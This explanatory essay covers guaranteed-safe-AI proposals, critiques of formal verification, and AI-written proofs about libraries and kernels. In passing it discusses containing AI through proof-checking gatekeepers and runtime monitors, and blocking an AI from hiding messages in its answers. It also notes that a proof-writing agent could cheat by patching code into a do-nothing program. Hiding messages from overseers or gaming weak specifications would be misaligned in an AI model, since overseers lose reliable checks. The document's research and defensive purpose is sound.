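# Whether consequential AI tasks can be recast into formally checkable forms

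## The proposal to recast tasks formally, and the objections to it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, chip or other engineered system meets a precisely stated requirement. Alan Turing proved properties of programs as early as 1949, and by 2000 chip designers routinely ran automatic provers over their designs. Proofs about whole programs stayed rare because people had to write them largely by hand, which took enormous labour. AI systems that write both programs and proofs reduce that labour. Since about 2023, some AI safety researchers have argued that much of the high-stakes work people may hand to AI should be recast so that the AI system delivers its output with a proof that it meets a stated requirement, and a small trusted program checks the proof.

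People state tasks such as keeping intruders out of a computer, or deciding who qualifies for a benefit, in ordinary language. Before any proof can begin, someone must replace the task with a formal version, the recast task. Supporters think this is possible for many important tasks. Skeptics answer that the hard part of such work lies in value judgments and in facts about an open world, and that no checker can verify either.

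### A specification, a proof and a checker

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, used the small example of a program that splits a whole number C into two factors. A formal specification states in a mathematical language what the output must satisfy. Here, it could require that for every whole number C, the program returns numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The specification does not include a method for finding A and B. Smith imagined a program that tries pairs of numbers until one works. The simplest program with the same behaviour returns A = 1 and B = C.

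The proof that this program meets its specification takes three steps. The program sets A = 1 and B = C. Arithmetic tells us that 1 × C = C. Substituting the first step into the second gives A × B = C. The proof doesn't require running the program, and it holds for every C, whereas a test covers only the numbers tried.

A proof checker is a program that goes through such lines one at a time and rejects the proof if it finds a line that is not justified by an axiom, a definition or a listed rule of inference applied to earlier lines. The author's identity, motives and methods do not affect the result. Someone trying to get a false theorem accepted would need at least one line that does not follow, and the checker would reject the proof at that line.

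Checkers can also be very small. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. It runs in time proportional to the length of the proof and handles any proof in standard set theory. Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols whose number grows exponentially with their length, while checking one takes a single pass. The proof can therefore come from a huge neural network that nobody understands, provided that people understand the 300-line checker. A proof supplied with an output is called a certificate. George Necula's 1998 thesis proposed this arrangement for software under the name "proof-carrying code".

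When given 14, Smith's program returns 1 and 14 instead of the intended 2 and 7. The proof was valid, but the specification didn't require the factors to differ from 1. Adding that condition still allows a program that returns −1 and −14. Excluding negative numbers as well makes the specification impossible to meet when C is 7, because a prime has no such factors. Each repair starts with a person noticing that the specification doesn't match what was intended. Smith granted that writing a proof often exposes these mistakes, because it forces people to state their assumptions. He still wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a proof only relates one formal description to another. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the result to mean what people take it to mean: the specification, the definitions, any model of the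 surroundings, and the checker.

### The guaranteed safe AI design

Unlike factoring, most consequential work requires facts about the world outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the proposal to include such facts. The paper, whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system, or a particular output of it, satisfies the specification relative to the model.

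The world model is needed because people usually care about outcomes, and without one a verifier can establish only relations between inputs and outputs. The AI system proposes something, the verifier tests the proposal against the specification inside the model, and only proposals that pass go further. The AI system may stay opaque. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should encode risk criteria, ideally ones that a society has settled by collective deliberation, and that the model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, erring where feasible on the side of allowing too many possible effects.

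They grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Partway up | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything humans might want, in all contexts (7) |
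| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | A search for failures that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

They say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A single system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a loose model of the people around it. For people, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system meets the specification under each, which avoids predicting what anyone will do.

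A footnote in the paper shows how uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. Suppose the specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 0.999 if ε is one in a million and about 0.37 if ε is one in a thousand. The proof covers only what happens inside the model, so the value of ε has to come from evidence and judgment about the world. It also has to hold even when a capable AI system is steering toward the situations the model describes worst, which is a demanding condition.

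Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a difficulty with writing the specification. Because "harm" is vague, a specification will often use a measurable proxy. A proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a strong optimiser optimises for it, which is known as the Goodhart effect. Partly for this reason, they require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further.

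The eight worked examples vary a good deal in how fully they recast the task in formal terms. For translating a program from C into Rust, the specification is that the two programs behave equivalently and that the new one lacks listed kinds of vulnerability, which is close to ordinary verification. For a medical diagnosis agent, the specification is that it diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body. The medical entry has the same layout as the translation entry, but it restates the original task without putting it into a checkable form.

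A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro had made a stronger claim, calling provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in their subtitle. Computer hardware would run only programs with a proof of compliance, and secure devices would check a proof before each action by drones, chip factories and other sensitive machines. AI would be allowed to discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs, but not to write the proof checker. Humans would keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. They expect most of the powerful systems people finally deploy to be conventional code that AI has written or extracted from neural networks, rather than neural networks themselves.

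To justify the word "only", they rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful adversary may well find out how. This is fair for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but it establishes much less for a property that concerns people or ecosystems. In that case, the missing proof means that the axioms allow some possible world in which the harm occurs, and axioms that describe the real world only roughly allow a great many such worlds.

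The proposal has since spread beyond safety research. In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) wants to bar AI agents in business from taking any action until an automatic prover has checked it against formal business rules.

### Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen authors, considers Andrew Dickson's critique one of the two most substantive. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes it extensively and answers it. Dickson starts from the premise that proofs concern symbols, so any proof applies to a simplified and uncertain representation of the world, never to the world itself. He cites the lander that carried NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that it would not fail because of bugs in its onboard program, but none covering the physical process of landing or a defective transistor in the computer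 that ran the program.

He then argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. He thinks nobody can expect a proof that a drone will never hurt anyone or that a chatbot will never misinform, and he sees even less hope for a proof that people won't lose control of advanced AI. Even with a good model, making a prediction requires detailed data about the starting state of the relevant part of the world, and for most threats those data do not exist. He doesn't expect AI to solve these problems in time. He accepts that AI will help find proofs, but modelling and specification come earlier and are harder, and if only a superintelligence can do them, the help will arrive after the danger. His last, more mundane objection is that someone with a proof about a machine still has to check that the physical machine is the one the proof describes.

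Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal methods, made the other critique in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. On this view, the guaranteed safe design has not solved the safety problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because somebody must now show that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why one thinks it would or would not.

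According to the talk, even a small neural network, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The talk also argues that explicit verified software will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so some AI will remain unverified and somebody will have to deal with its risks.

Recasting a task formally does only move the problem, as critics charge, but the move is worthwhile if it makes the problem easier to inspect. Outsiders can read an explicit world model and look for what it omits, which they cannot do with a few billion numerical weights. The quality of these models varies enormously from one domain to another, and neither Dickson nor Hatfield-Dodds shows that they must be bad in all of them.

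### What Ammann and Omohundro answer, and what they give up

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be right without being exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without specifying the actual temperature. Safety requires a sound over-approximation, a model that allows at least everything that can really happen, so that whatever is provably safe in the model is safe in fact. Complete data about the starting state then matter much less. The weak point is that the soundness of such a model is itself a claim about the world. One of her examples is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained in a simulation where three imaginary springs represented the soft rubber of the bat. The robot played well, but she acknowledges that the approximation had no certified error bound. As a safeguard, she suggests a runtime monitor, a component that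 watches for observations that the model doesn't allow and triggers a fallback.

She also rejects the choice Dickson offers between certainty and mere estimates. Some proofs give a yes-or-no answer, such as that two subsystems will never operate at the same time. Others establish a bound, such as that the chance of a component exceeding 15°C during its operation is at most 1%. Proofs of convergence are weaker still. They show that a calculation would arrive at a valid bound if it ran long enough, but not how close it has come so far. A proved bound of 1% falls well short of certainty, but it differs in kind from an engineer's estimate of 1%, because the true chance cannot turn out to be 3% as long as the model holds. On this point, Dickson's complaint fits the 2023 paper better than the 2024 one, since Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in the earlier paper of what is "provably impossible" for an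 AI system of any intelligence.

Ammann answers several other objections more briefly. She argues that the size of neural networks doesn't matter because the guarantees concern the formal model, not the weights. A guarantee that lasts only a short time is still useful if the system switches to a simpler, safe controller whenever a new proof fails to arrive. Cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware can tie a proof to a particular machine. To stop an AI system from hiding a message in a correct answer, she would also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give the answer or withhold it, which leaves it one bit of influence. Finally, every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, but this one requires that they be written down.

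Ammann concedes considerable limits to the approach. It suits domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids, supply chains and the software underlying critical infrastructure. She does not think it promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety in. It also suits problems that depend on individual people's behavior poorly, unless that behavior averages out. The approach aims to contain an advanced AI system and get useful work out of it, not to shape its goals, and she leaves aside systems able to discover and exploit new physics. She would not fully automate the writing of world models either, since mistakes or deliberate deception could enter at that step. That limits how far AI can answer Dickson's point about timing. Ammann cited a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a set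 of formal mathematics problems, and provers have gone far beyond that since, but Dickson had already granted the proving part.

In a comment under her post, Omohundro argues instead that a complex system without a proof is very likely unsafe, and that powerful AI will find the vulnerability. He does not claim that formal proof makes safety easy. He wants engineers to design systems so that proofs about them are possible, rather than try to verify arbitrary systems or large neural networks. They would also put a gatekeeper between the AI and the world that lets through only solutions with a valid proof. The gatekeeper can enforce a rule without containing any theory of harm. For example, a DNA synthesizer could be limited to sequences that a biosafety board has approved. This comes close to accepting Hatfield-Dodds's description, because the board judges what is harmful and the proof covers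 only the enforcement of its decision.

Hatfield-Dodds, replying under the same post, remained unconvinced, arguing that advocates discuss well-understood closed domains when the subject is feasibility, but the urgent need for guarantees on near-future AI when the subject is importance. Hatfield-Dodds called the scheme "vaporware" and said a demonstration project would be more persuasive than further argument. Another commenter thought this unfair to a proposal less than a year old. Hatfield-Dodds also held that monitoring a system at run time would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This seems mistaken, since the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, which is what the monitor checks. The complaint about shifting domains is harder to dismiss, and Ammann's own list of exclusions supports it. A further commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if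 people confined powerful AI to tasks with provably sound and unique solutions, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

### The same quarrel between 1979 and 1988

Computer scientists had debated much of this before. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read, retell, generalise and use the proof. Proofs about programs, they argued, are so long, shallow and dull that nobody will read them, so nobody has grounds to believe them. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of output and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that no verifier would ever return that message for a real system of sufficient size.

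Engineers have since proved the full functional correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel, and a small program checks the proof, so nobody needs to read the 20,000 lines. The paper's other objections have lasted better. Requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so the transition between them "must necessarily be informal". A proof that a program matches its specification has value only if the two have separate origins, yet in practice people revise each to fit the other. Real specifications are also long and complicated. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Confidence in verification also carries a risk. De Millo and colleagues compared the *Titanic* to Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any.

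Omohundro still blames that paper for setting computer science back by decades. Leslie Lamport, who answered it at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*, later gave a milder verdict. He thought the paper made excellent observations but offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a view of verification held only by its most naive proponents, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

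Smith shifted the argument from the program to the model behind it. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up echoes from the risen moon. Smith argued that a proof of the warning program would probably not have helped, because the program and its specification would have shared a model that left out the moon. Logic has a precise theory of how programs and descriptions relate to a model, but no such theory of how the model relates to the world. A sound over-approximation would partly help, since a model that allowed any radar echo would have covered the moon without anyone thinking of it. But nobody could have proved in such a model that an echo came from missiles, so it would not have helped the station distinguish missiles from the moon.

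The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that algorithms are logical structures and so can be proved correct, but that programs are causal models of those structures, and a completely reliable guarantee of how they will perform "is not even a theoretical possibility". Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that physics is in the same position. Newton's theorems are about a mathematical model of the planets, and people use them to predict eclipses and land on the moon. Fetzer's argument therefore counts only against people who would stop testing once they had a proof. According to Paulson, the seL4 developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it does not cover, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test the verified code itself, to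 confirm that its interface is the one they intended.

### Four questions for each case

These exchanges do not settle the value of any particular recasting, which depends on details that general arguments do not supply: what the checker checks; what specification it checks against, and who wrote it; what assumptions about the machine, the model and the surroundings the check rests on; and what the recasting leaves out. The last detail concerns coverage, the share of the original task, or of its risks, that the formal check reaches. In Smith's factoring program, the checker confirms that A × B = C for every C, against a one-line formula that the programmer wrote. This result depends on the compiler and hardware working correctly, and the recasting leaves out why anyone wanted the factors.

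## Open-source libraries: proving that compiled code does not crash

A software library is a collection of functions that other programs call, for example to unpack a file or read an image. Many widely used libraries are open source and written in C or C++. In these languages, a small mistake can let a program read or write memory beyond the block meant for its data, and attackers use such mistakes to steal secrets or take over a machine. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced that Anthropic's model Claude had produced machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project, OSS-Verify, as a defence for a time when AI can easily find and exploit bugs. The recast task is narrower than making these libraries secure,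 and a critique published in November 2026 discusses how much narrower it is.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on enormous numbers of random or mutated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer produces only strings of bytes, so developers write a short program called a fuzz harness to pass those bytes to the library. A harness for an image library might open the bytes as an image, decode it and close it. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such harnesses for open-source projects. Many memory errors don't crash the program right away, so developers usually compile the code with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't or does something the language leaves undefined.

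OSS-Verify uses these harnesses as specifications. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, the critique mentioned above, describe the steps. A compiler turns the library, the harness and the sanitizer checks into one executable file, or binary, for RISC-V processors. The pipeline then combines that binary with Theorem's formal descriptions of a RISC-V processor and of a Linux process, and generates a theorem in the language of Rocq, a proof checker. In simplified form, the theorem reads:

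The binary terminates normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, for every memory layout and every operating system response that the model allows.

Normal termination excludes crashes, memory errors, failed assertions and endless loops. Software generates the entire statement. Engineers can raise the 64 MB limit by regenerating the statement with a higher setting and repeating the proof.

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. A proof covers them by reasoning about what each step of the program does for any input. Suppose a loop reads an input of n bytes one at a time, using a counter i that starts at 0, and continues only while i < n. The statement i ≤ n holds at the start, and each pass through the loop preserves it, because the loop adds 1 only after checking that i < n. The same check guarantees that every read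 falls inside the input. This argument works for any n. Proofs about real binaries are very long because they use many such statements, called invariants, and spell out the effect of every machine instruction. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a binary of 18,000 instructions, and about 180 million lines for the whole project.

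Proving things about the binary, rather than about the C code that programmers read, has two advantages. Machine code has a definite meaning, whereas C leaves the effect of many operations undefined. Nobody has to trust the compiler either, since any error it introduced is already in the binary. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reasons for a similar project at the security firm Zellic, and adds that one model of the processor works for programs from many compilers and languages.

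### What happens when a proof fails

A Claude agent writes the proof, and Rocq's kernel, the small core of the checker, accepts or rejects it. If the library contains a bug that the harness can reach, no valid proof exists, and the agent gets stuck at a particular point. For example, it may need to show that a read stays within a 100-byte block when nothing earlier in the program keeps the position below 100. The case it cannot rule out, here a position of 100 or more, describes the bug. The agent can then look for an input that produces this case, which would give developers a crash they can reproduce.

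The agent then patches the library, the pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched binary, and the agent tries again. This gives it an obvious way to cheat, since a program that does nothing at all never crashes. Lim and colleagues report that the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change. (Agents that exploit weak specifications are a larger problem with coding tasks in general.)

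Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points (harnesses) across the 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the work took a few weeks. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat that is now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. Lim and colleagues note that some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzers rarely find these because they run many short inputs each second. A proof is not limited to short inputs, so it can cover cases that the original fuzz test would probably miss.

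A proof may get stuck because the code has a bug or because the proof is too hard for the agent. Anthropic also published specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The figure of 239 counts only successes, so it doesn't measure how often the method works on a library picked at random.

### What people still have to trust

According to Lim and colleagues, the trusted base of OSS-Verify consists of the harnesses and theorem statements, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and the Rocq checker and the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on.

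The models describe a fairly simple computer. According to EconoTimes, each program runs as a single thread with a fixed memory limit, and the binary is static, meaning it contains all the library code it uses. Real programs often run several threads, and two threads that change the same data at once can corrupt it even if each would be harmless alone. Most also load shared libraries when they start, so the code that runs alongside the proved code may differ between machines. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic loading and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks.

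A gap also remains between the binary that Claude proved safe and the binaries people use. Phones and servers mostly have ARM and x86 processors rather than RISC-V ones, and their software is normally compiled without the sanitizer checks, so the same source code becomes different instructions. A proof that no sanitizer check ever fires on RISC-V is strong evidence that the source code is sound, but applying the result to a laptop still requires trusting a compiler. The gap is closing. Leip describes the Zellic work as the first published end-to-end proof about a Linux process running an ordinary 64-bit x86 binary. Leip also says that the x86 instruction set is notably harder to model than RISC-V, so it is understandable that OSS-Verify started with RISC-V.

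None of these assumptions seems especially doubtful. Engineers understand processors better than anyone understands a patient's body or a city street, and they can test a processor model against real chips as often as they like. This is probably about as favourable a case as the world-model part of the guaranteed safe design will get, but the harness deserves more suspicion.

### Software that never crashes and is still wrong

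Theorems of the OSS-Verify kind would hold for a decompression function that always returned an empty file, or a login function that accepted every password, because neither would crash, unless the harness contained an assertion that would fail. Many harnesses do contain such assertions. For example, a compression harness may compress its input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original. A proof that this harness terminates normally also shows that no data are lost. How much correct behaviour a proof covers therefore depends on what a developer happened to write into the harness.

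Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addresses logic bugs, which a proof that code does not crash leaves out. In these bugs, software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, but rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. One theorem template could serve 239 harnesses because a crash means the same thing in any program. But a rule such as "only the owner of an account may close it" is specific to one program, and somebody has to write it down before a checker can use it.

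OSS-Verify went a little further in two side projects that OpenNET describes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. In the other, AI wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining disagreements, roughly 850, were known edge cases. Only a comparison with CPython itself could reveal them, because the proof shows only that the new interpreter matches the formal description.

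*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports proofs about the machine code of the reference library for Signal, the encrypted messaging app. The proofs cover authentication and forward secrecy, the property that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. These properties don't come from a template, so people guided an AI agent in writing the specifications and approved the results. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which readers have to trust or inspect. For one library, this is a much stronger result than crash-freedom, but it needed much more human judgment about what to prove.

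### A proof that holds for a library with a bug

Lim and colleagues, fuzzing specialists at the National University of Singapore, accept that OSS-Verify's proofs are valid. But they argue that a fuzz harness is a poor specification, even for crashes, because it typically calls a few functions in one fixed order with fixed settings. The proof then covers only that way of using the library.

They illustrate this with a small invented library for reading data in pieces. One function opens a stream of data, a read function copies the next piece into the caller's buffer, and a third function closes the stream. The library stores the total length of the stream, cap, and the current position, pos. When a caller asks for more bytes than are left, the read function should reduce the request to cap − pos, but it mistakenly reduces it to cap.

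The harness opens a stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the stream. On the first read pos is 0, so cap − pos equals cap and the mistake has no effect. The theorem is true for every input up to 64 MB, and the checker accepts a proof of it. But suppose an ordinary program opens a 64-byte stream and requests 40 bytes twice. The first read leaves pos at 40, with 24 bytes remaining. On the second, the function compares 40 with 64, allows the request and copies 40 bytes starting at position 40. The last 16 bytes come from beyond the end of the stream, so whatever is stored there, perhaps a password, ends up in the caller's buffer.

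The example is artificial, but real harnesses are also narrow. Claude's proofs are public for 32 of the 123 libraries, and Lim and colleagues examined 29 of these. They left out one program that is not really a library, and two encryption libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness for that many would be too large to review. On average, the existing fuzz harnesses refer to 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs.

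| Library | Purpose | Functions in the fuzz harness | Functions in the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cgif | Writing GIF images | 100% | 100% |
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| zstd | Compression | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | Capturing network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | Reading JSON data | 6.5% | 100% |
| Varnish | Speeding up websites | 0.7% | 71.7% |

These percentages overstate how much of a library's behavior the harnesses test, since a harness can call every function but in only one order. They may also understate the harnesses' value for security, because developers choose to fuzz the functions that take in untrusted files, which matter more for security than the rest. Even so, calling a library "verified" is misleading when the theorem covers one sequence of calls to a fifteenth of its functions.

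Lim and colleagues propose verification harnesses, which are meant to represent every legal way of using a library. A harness treats its input as a list of commands. In the example, one byte selects open, read or close, and the next supplies a number such as the length of the read. Since the theorem covers all inputs, it covers every sequence of calls that the commands can express. Some sequences misuse the library, such as reading from a closed stream, and a crash there would not show a bug in the library. The harness therefore tracks whether a stream is open and skips illegal commands.

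AI agents write these harnesses. One agent reads the library's code and documentation and extracts rules about the order of calls and the values callers may pass. Another states the ordering rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and a third writes the harness. Spot checks and a language model acting as judge test the rules, and people then review each harness. The new harnesses mention 89.3% of functions on average and together enforce 234 ordering rules.

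The printed harness for the invented library shows how hard it is to capture "every legal use", even with three functions and about fifty lines of code. It takes the length of each read modulo 64, so it never reads more than 63 bytes, although the buffer holds 64 and the original fuzz harness requested all 64. A single byte gives the size of each stream, which limits streams to 255 bytes. The harness also never opens two streams at once, though Lim and colleagues list several open streams among the legal uses that a fuzz harness misses. Each omission is easy to repair once someone notices it, and none hides the bug in the example. But without those repairs, a proof about this harness would not cover every well-behaved program either.

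Another weakness is that the agents rely on the library's own code. If the code mishandles a certain order of calls, an agent may conclude that the order is illegal and exclude it, and the proof will then succeed without covering the bug. De Millo and colleagues asked that a specification originate separately from the program. The harness doesn't meet that requirement in this case, although the documentation and the review make it partly independent.

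Nobody has yet proved a theorem about any of the 29 new harnesses, which Lim and colleagues released as challenges. They are harder because there is no limit on the number of calls, and each call changes the library's state. A proof needs an invariant that every legal call preserves. For the small library, it is pos ≤ cap. If the read function cuts requests down to cap − pos, the new position pos + len is at most cap, so the invariant still holds. In the faulty version, the new position can be as much as 2 × cap, and the proof fails at the line with the bug. Real libraries need invariants about linked structures in memory and buffer ownership. Lim and colleagues doubt that agents can handle these in machine code without recovering some of the structure of the source. The harnesses are already useful for plain fuzzing, which found new bugs, though *Pre-QED* gives no count of them.

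### lean-zip and the faults outside its proofs

OSS-Verify's proofs were written for existing libraries, whereas in lean-zip ten AI agents wrote a new implementation of zlib alongside the proofs about it. They wrote both in Lean, which is a programming language and a proof checker. Kim Morrison led the project, according to *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026). One of lean-zip's main theorems is that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte and at any compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original.

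Unlike crash-freedom, this is a statement about correct behaviour. It still has a loophole like the one in Smith's factoring program, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor, whereas an attacker would send a file made by hand. Further proofs about the compression format narrow these gaps.

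*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 attempt to break lean-zip. A programmer gave the code to a Claude agent with a set of fuzzing tools, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the proofs would not discourage the agent. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers and made more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the compression code written in Lean, but it did find two faults.

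One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file states the size of its compressed data, and the archive reader used this number without comparing it to the size of the actual file. When given a 156-byte file with a stated data size of several exabytes, the program tried to allocate more memory than the machine had and crashed. The standard unzip program checks the stated size first.

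The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on for basic services such as memory. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes and uses the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Computers usually hold such numbers in 64 bits, so a sum that reaches 2⁶⁴ wraps around to 0. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, 24 + n becomes 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. An attacker could trigger this with another 156-byte ZIP file, because the archive reader passed the false size straight to the runtime. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, when a fix was pending.

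The theorem is still true despite both faults. It did not cover the archive reader, and the runtime was in the trusted base. The theorem is about mathematical functions, and the compiled program behaves like them only if the runtime is correct. According to the same account, Yang and colleagues had a similar result in 2011 when they tested CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, and found bugs in the part without proofs but none in the verified optimisation passes. Both episodes reflect well on the proved code, but they also suggest that attackers will look next at the unproved code around it.

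In a project like OSS-Verify, a proof about the binary would have had to cover the runtime, because the runtime's code is part of the finished executable. The attempt would have stalled at the sum 24 + n if the harness could request a read of that size. A harness that only compressed and decompressed data in memory would never have made that request.

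## Two operating-system kernels: what a proof cost in 2009 and costs now

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Two kernels of similar size now have machine-checked proofs, completed seventeen years apart. People wrote the proof for seL4 by hand. AI agents wrote the proof for xv6, a kernel used in teaching, under the direction of Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who report it in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much AI has cut the cost of a proof, and whether proof can now compete with testing and code review, the methods nearly everyone uses to check software.

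### seL4 and the price of a hand-written proof

The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. Its original proof, finished in 2009, shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts about 25 person-years for the whole project, including design, coding and a good deal of new research and tool-building. The group thinks it could repeat the work in fewer than ten. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later additions, including proofs that the compiled binary matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules.

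In *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a member of the seL4 team puts the cost of designing, writing and proving the kernel at less than $400 per line, excluding one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. According to the same post, Pistachio, an earlier kernel that similarly skilled people built without any proof, cost two to three times less, which works out at $130 to $200 per line. According to Trustworthy Systems, certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security, costs $1,000 per line by the industry's rule of thumb, or $8.7 million for seL4, and gives less assurance than the proof.

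So by 2009 a proof could cost less than the most demanding kind of conventional assurance, if one accepts the estimates of the people who did the proof. But very little software gets that kind of assurance. For other software, a proof meant paying two or three times as much per line and finding people able to write the proof.

The expense is easier to justify when a small verified program protects a lot of unverified software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this on real vehicles in its HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme, which put seL4 on an autonomous helicopter. Kaashoek and Zeldovich summarise the kernel's isolation proofs as showing that untrusted components cannot interfere with critical ones. Engineers could therefore leave the untrusted components unproved. The proofs do not establish that the critical components fly the helicopter well, and they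 do not cover its aerodynamics.

### What the xv6 theorem covers

MIT's xv6 is a small Unix-like system with files, processes and pipes, and its kernel runs on several processor cores at once. Its designers did not plan for verification. As in the OSS-Verify project, the proof is about the compiled RISC-V binary.

Under the main theorem, if the user types `echo hello world`, the only output the system can produce on the console is "hello world" or one of a list of errors, such as a failure to start the program when memory runs out. This holds for every order in which eight cores, the disk and the interrupts might act, and across power failures at any moment. The theorem also covers several other commands and combinations of them. For even this simple statement to be true, the kernel has to manage memory correctly, schedule processes, recover its files after a crash and protect itself from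 whatever programs the user runs.

A system that never printed anything would also satisfy the xv6 theorem, because the theorem restricts the output without requiring any. Kaashoek and Zeldovich rule this out informally, by running xv6 and seeing that it prints. They also did not prove that one process cannot learn another's data. But neither result is simply stronger than the other, because the seL4 proof is for a single core and assumes some hardware behaviour, such as how the processor translates memory addresses, that the xv6 proof derives from a detailed processor model.

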